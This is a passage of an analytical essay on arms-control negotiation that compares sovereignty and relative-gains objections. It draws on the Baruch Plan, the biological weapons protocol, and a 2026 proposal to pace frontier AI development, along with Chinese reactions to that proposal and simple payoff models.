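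## Does treating the wrong objection produce bad agreements?

Money and chips would not win over a government that objects to foreign inspectors, and better inspections would not win over one that expects a limit to favour its rival. This suggests that negotiators who mistake one objection for the other will write bad agreements. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sovereignty costs and relative gains are different reasons for refusing a limit.
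2. Each reason responds to a different remedy.
3. A remedy for one can make the other worse.
4. Therefore, negotiators who misread a government's reason will produce an agreement that it refuses, or one that is hollow or unstable.

A hollow agreement is one that states sign because it hardly restrains them. An unstable agreement works until a state leaves over the neglected objection, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty over the ratio of warship tonnage it set.

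Relative-gains fears and sovereignty concerns are different by definition, since only the sovereignty concerns would remain if the rival disappeared. But real governments often have both, so "the wrong objection" may just mean the less important one.

The remedies overlap more than the argument implies. Monitoring that revealed only whether a state was complying would reassure its rival about cheating and spare the monitored state foreign inspectors. A remedy aimed at the wrong objection can also work if it is generous enough. In an earlier example, a leader accepted inspectors it disliked in return for a transfer of 3, although the transfer did nothing to address that objection.

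A remedy for one objection can make the other worse. Inspectors reduce the fear of cheating but add to the sovereignty cost, while purely national enforcement reduces the sovereignty cost but adds to the fear of cheating. Concluding that treating the wrong objection produces bad agreements would still require evidence that misreading a government's motive has spoiled agreements, since many fail even when everyone understands the objections.

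### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the new United Nations set up a commission to propose ways of controlling them. That March, a group of American officials and experts under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a report. They thought inspectors could not reliably police nationally controlled nuclear plants, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. They proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of the industry instead. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever the uranium was for.

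President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added much tougher language about punishment. He presented the plan on 14 June, and Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines | States would keep their own mines and plants |
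| Inspection | The authority's inspectors would have access to every country and license other nuclear work | No international inspectors; each state would punish violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator | The veto would remain |
| American bombs | The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working | Every state would destroy its bombs within three months of the ban taking effect |

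At the end of December 1946, the UN commission endorsed the main American ideas by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet position moved a little in June 1947, when Gromyko proposed that an international commission periodically inspect nuclear facilities, but he still rejected international ownership. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

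Gromyko often stated the Soviet objection in terms of sovereignty. In a speech to the Security Council in March 1947, he argued that the proposed authority would interfere in the economic life of other countries. But he also said that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would control the authority. This objection falls between the two motives, since the Soviet Union disliked outside authority partly because its rival's friends would run it. An authority with a friendlier majority might have troubled the Soviet Union less.

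The timing of American disarmament gave the Soviet Union a plainer reason to fear falling behind. It would have had to open its territory to a survey for uranium and give up its weapons work while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last bomb was gone, American engineers would have known how to build another. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so the main Soviet objection was probably the fear of falling behind.

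The Americans worried more about cheating. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it. International ownership, inspection and punishment without a veto all addressed this fear, but they also raised the sovereignty cost for the Soviet Union and would have left it without a bomb while the United States kept its own for a time. Gromyko's proposal would have ended the American monopoly quickly but left the United States unable to check for secret bombs.

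Each government had therefore offered a remedy for its own fear. This supports the claim that a remedy for one objection can worsen another, but it doesn't show that the Americans misread Soviet motives. Baruch insisted on punishment even though Acheson warned that this would make a Soviet refusal more likely.

Historians disagree about whether other terms would have worked. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other required. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) is more critical of the American terms. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays Stalin as determined to restore the balance of power with his own bomb. If Holloway is right, understanding Soviet motives correctly would have helped Truman see that he had little to offer, but it would not have produced an agreement.

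### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a good example of a hollow agreement. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol to give the convention a way to check compliance. By the spring of 2001, the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text of about 210 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept a limited number of randomly chosen visits, and admit investigators if another member suspected a violation. During a visit, the host would be able to cover equipment and withhold information unrelated to the convention.

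On 25 July 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the protocol, even with further changes. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also worried that other members would use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

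Taken at face value, these reasons combine a fear of cheating with a fear of exposing secrets. They therefore belong with relative-gains fears, although the United States had no single rival in mind.

Tóth's compromise was a reasonable response to these worries. The limits on visits protected secrets, but they also made it easier to hide a weapons programme. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington would not accept even the least monitoring that would have satisfied it. The negotiators seem to have understood the objection, since they wrote many pages of protections for the host, but they couldn't find a level of inspection that was both useful and safe.

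Supporters of the protocol disputed Mahley's account. They pointed out that American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits and then complained that the visits were weak. They also thought that some checks would be better than none. Kenneth Ward, however, argued in 2004 that the mandate for the talks had doomed them from the start.

Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando suggested in 2003 that the US government wanted to protect secret research on defence against biological weapons. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times reported that the United States had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily someone else could do it. The government also planned to make a more potent form of anthrax. Inspectors might have mistaken such work for a weapons programme, or learned from it.

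The George W. Bush administration may also have rejected the biological weapons protocol on sovereignty grounds. In the same year, it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Its alternative to the biological weapons protocol relied heavily on countries passing their own criminal laws. If the administration disliked binding treaties in general, it would have refused even a protocol that exposed no secrets.

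Later that year the United States proposed ending the mandate for the talks, and negotiations on the protocol never resumed. Better inspection technology might have saved the agreement if secrecy was the real reason, but years of work on it would have changed nothing if the administration mainly disliked binding treaties. The argument about misreading motives has some force here, because anyone deciding what to try next would have needed to know the actual motive.

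### Slowing down while staying ahead

Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States still had an advantage. Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal raises a similar problem for AI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress has accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He fears progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

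He would let companies keep training models, but more slowly, so that they have time to make each one safe and outside evaluators have time to check. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from such weak models.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as its employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where current law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Associated Press reported that Amodei told CBS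 the long-term aim with China was a "speed limit" on AI progress, though he expected this to be very difficult.

Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead. According to *The Race to What?*, a critical blog post (Bauschard, 2026), his essay argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He expects those projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He fears that even if they escaped disaster, China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

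Amodei therefore urged governments not to sell China advanced chips and to prevent chip smuggling. He also wanted them to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) again combines firm export controls and coordination with China on safety.

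#### The Chinese response

Chinese critics noticed the combination immediately. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

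China Daily, a state-run newspaper, compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences of AI alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that a Global Times editorial argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would itself increase the risk of losing control.

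Some of the distrust concerned companies more than countries. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared that a few technology companies would keep the best systems for a tiny minority. Cheap and open access might satisfy Liu, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared American military power.

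These responses mostly concern uneven effects, which inspections would not change.

#### Whether the parts fit together

If the United States slows down alone, it gives up some of its lead. Suppose it is seven months ahead and its companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continue as before. The American companies make six months of normal progress and the Chinese companies make twelve, so the lead shrinks to one month. Whatever speed the Americans choose, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay before Chinese companies catch up. Amodei wants a year or two, which would require either a larger lead or Chinese cooperation.

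ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic. It cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap by distillation, and they save effort by adopting methods that American companies have already tested. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

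In the example, if Chinese companies then worked at three-quarters of their normal speed, they would make nine months of progress in the year and the American lead would fall to four months instead of one. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not reduce the lead at all, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so these estimates could easily be wrong.

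If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead without an agreement. Those two goals in Amodei's plan would then be compatible, but China's cooperation is harder to reconcile with them.

Suppose that a joint slowdown is worth 8 to China and 14 to the United States, which gains more because it also keeps its lead. If k is China's sensitivity to the gap, Grieco's formula puts the agreement's value to China at 8 − 6k, so China refuses when k is above about 1.3. If a wider lead raises the American gain to 20, China refuses when k is above about 0.7. Trying to maximize the American lead would therefore make the agreement less attractive to China.

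Export controls could instead make China more willing to sign, as McGuire hopes. If they worsened China's position without an agreement enough to raise its gain from signing from 8 to 14, China would accept at any k up to about 2.3. The outcome depends on whether the controls worsen that position faster than they increase the American advantage.

Pressure has other risks. China can retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears losing control of advanced AI but assumes that China could reliably use it to dominate others. The objection is fair, although Amodei expects only that one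 or the other would happen.

The plan can work as American policy, but it is a poor offer to China. A fixed lead could at least be written into a treaty, as the naval ratio was, but China would have much less reason to sign one that left the United States free to widen the gap. Amodei's proposal is still more generous than Baruch's in one respect, because he wants American companies to accept evaluators and slow down before China promises anything.

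That could help meet the demand, made through Chinese state media, that American rules bind American companies first. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has already largely met this demand, because it restricted the release of some American models while leaving Chinese open models alone.

Chinese state television had also asked the two governments to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks they should start with that distinction by narrowly defining the threats that would justify slowing down. It also suggests that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, because it sees no lasting competitive advantage in keeping that research secret.

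Publishing safety research would limit neither country's sovereignty much and could leave the American chip controls in place. It might still help a rival, because a company can sell a model more widely if the model reliably does what people want. With chips, safety and competition are even harder to separate. A cap on training computation that prevents a dangerous model also prevents a profitable one, and a government that refuses the cap can honestly claim to be protecting either.

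### Technologies without a substitute

Negotiators who understood every objection might still fail, because states may refuse to give up a powerful weapon that has no substitute. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

Several well-known agreements fit this pattern. The naval powers that limited battleships could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft. The United States gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles left both superpowers with other missiles that could reach many of the same targets. In each case, a government could accept the limit without trusting its rival with its survival.

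Frontier AI may have no such replacement. A cap on training would leave armies with their existing models and smaller, specialised systems, which might be enough for many purposes. But a government that had only these would be vulnerable if its rival secretly trained something far better. Weaker substitutes would therefore require more reliable monitoring.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues also doubt that great powers would accept it, since they have never submitted to monitoring as invasive as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of other states. Inspectors can count explosive shells without making them less effective, but listing the flaws that a cyber weapon exploits gives the rival a chance to fix them.

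The finding is a serious warning, but it rests on a small number of technologies, and governments rarely thought that those technologies might escape their control. A weapon is of little use to a government that cannot control it, so a government convinced of this danger might give up the technology without a substitute. Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe in the danger, and neither inspections nor payments will change what they believe.

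Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider several ways to govern military uses of AI. The one with the strongest precedent is modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with added rules on how states may use the technology. It would keep advanced AI from spreading but let the leading powers build more of it, so it would not limit frontier development in the United States or China.

Another is what they call International Monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. They note that many scholars and officials preferred this solution for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. It would need less invasive monitoring than a system in which every country had its own frontier programme, though it might erode national sovereignty.

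Acheson and Lilienthal's reasoning explains part of the advantage. If only one international project could carry out large training runs, inspectors who found another large run would not need to determine its purpose. The fear of uneven effects would also shrink, because no country would own the best models. But governments would have to hand over their most valuable technology, and their fear of rivals would return in disputes over who ran the project. China could complain about a majority friendly to the United States, much as Gromyko did in 1947.

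If states agree on nothing, one of them might dominate AI through an ever-growing lead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also list this as a possible outcome, and perhaps the one with the gravest ethical problems. They warn that the dominant state might show less restraint than the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons. A successful attempt to make the American lead as large as possible could produce this outcome, whatever the intentions behind it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which of the deliberate approaches is most feasible.

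### Treating both objections at once

If governments usually object to both relative gains and sovereignty costs, negotiators might do better to address both than to work out which matters more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty came close to doing this with its X-ray scanner.

Suppose that a limit is worth 5 to a government before counting its objections, and that negotiators do not know whether the government mainly dislikes outside control or fears cheating. A government that dislikes outside control would lose 8 from intrusive inspection and 2 from light monitoring. One that fears cheating would lose 2 from intrusive inspection and 8 from light monitoring. Either kind of government would lose 4 from a third option, less revealing monitoring.

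| Monitoring | Value if it mainly dislikes outside control | Value if it mainly fears cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspection | −3 | 3 |
| Light monitoring | 3 | −3 |
| Less revealing monitoring | 1 | 1 |

If negotiators choose intrusive or light monitoring, they need to guess correctly why the other government objects. Less revealing monitoring works for either kind of government, so negotiators with a good enough compromise don't need to know the government's motive.

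The compromise can still fail with both kinds of government. If less revealing monitoring lowered the agreement's value to each by 6 instead of 4, both would value it at −1 and refuse it. By Mahley's account, something similar happened to the biological weapons protocol. In the example, negotiators who knew a government's motive could still have got its signature by choosing intrusive inspection if it feared cheating, or light monitoring if it disliked outside control.

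A payment of slightly more than 1 would also rescue the compromise, but the other side has to provide it, and may fear falling behind if it does so in chips or models. Treating both objections in both countries may therefore require concessions that outweigh the agreement's value to them, and the negotiators would have to decide which concessions to drop.

Negotiators might learn which objection a government holds by offering it a choice between closer inspection with a right to leave quickly and lighter inspection with a longer commitment. A government that feared cheating should prefer closer inspection, and one that disliked foreign inspectors should prefer lighter inspection. A government that planned to cheat would also prefer lighter inspection, so its rival would still have to decide whether to believe its stated reason for choosing it.
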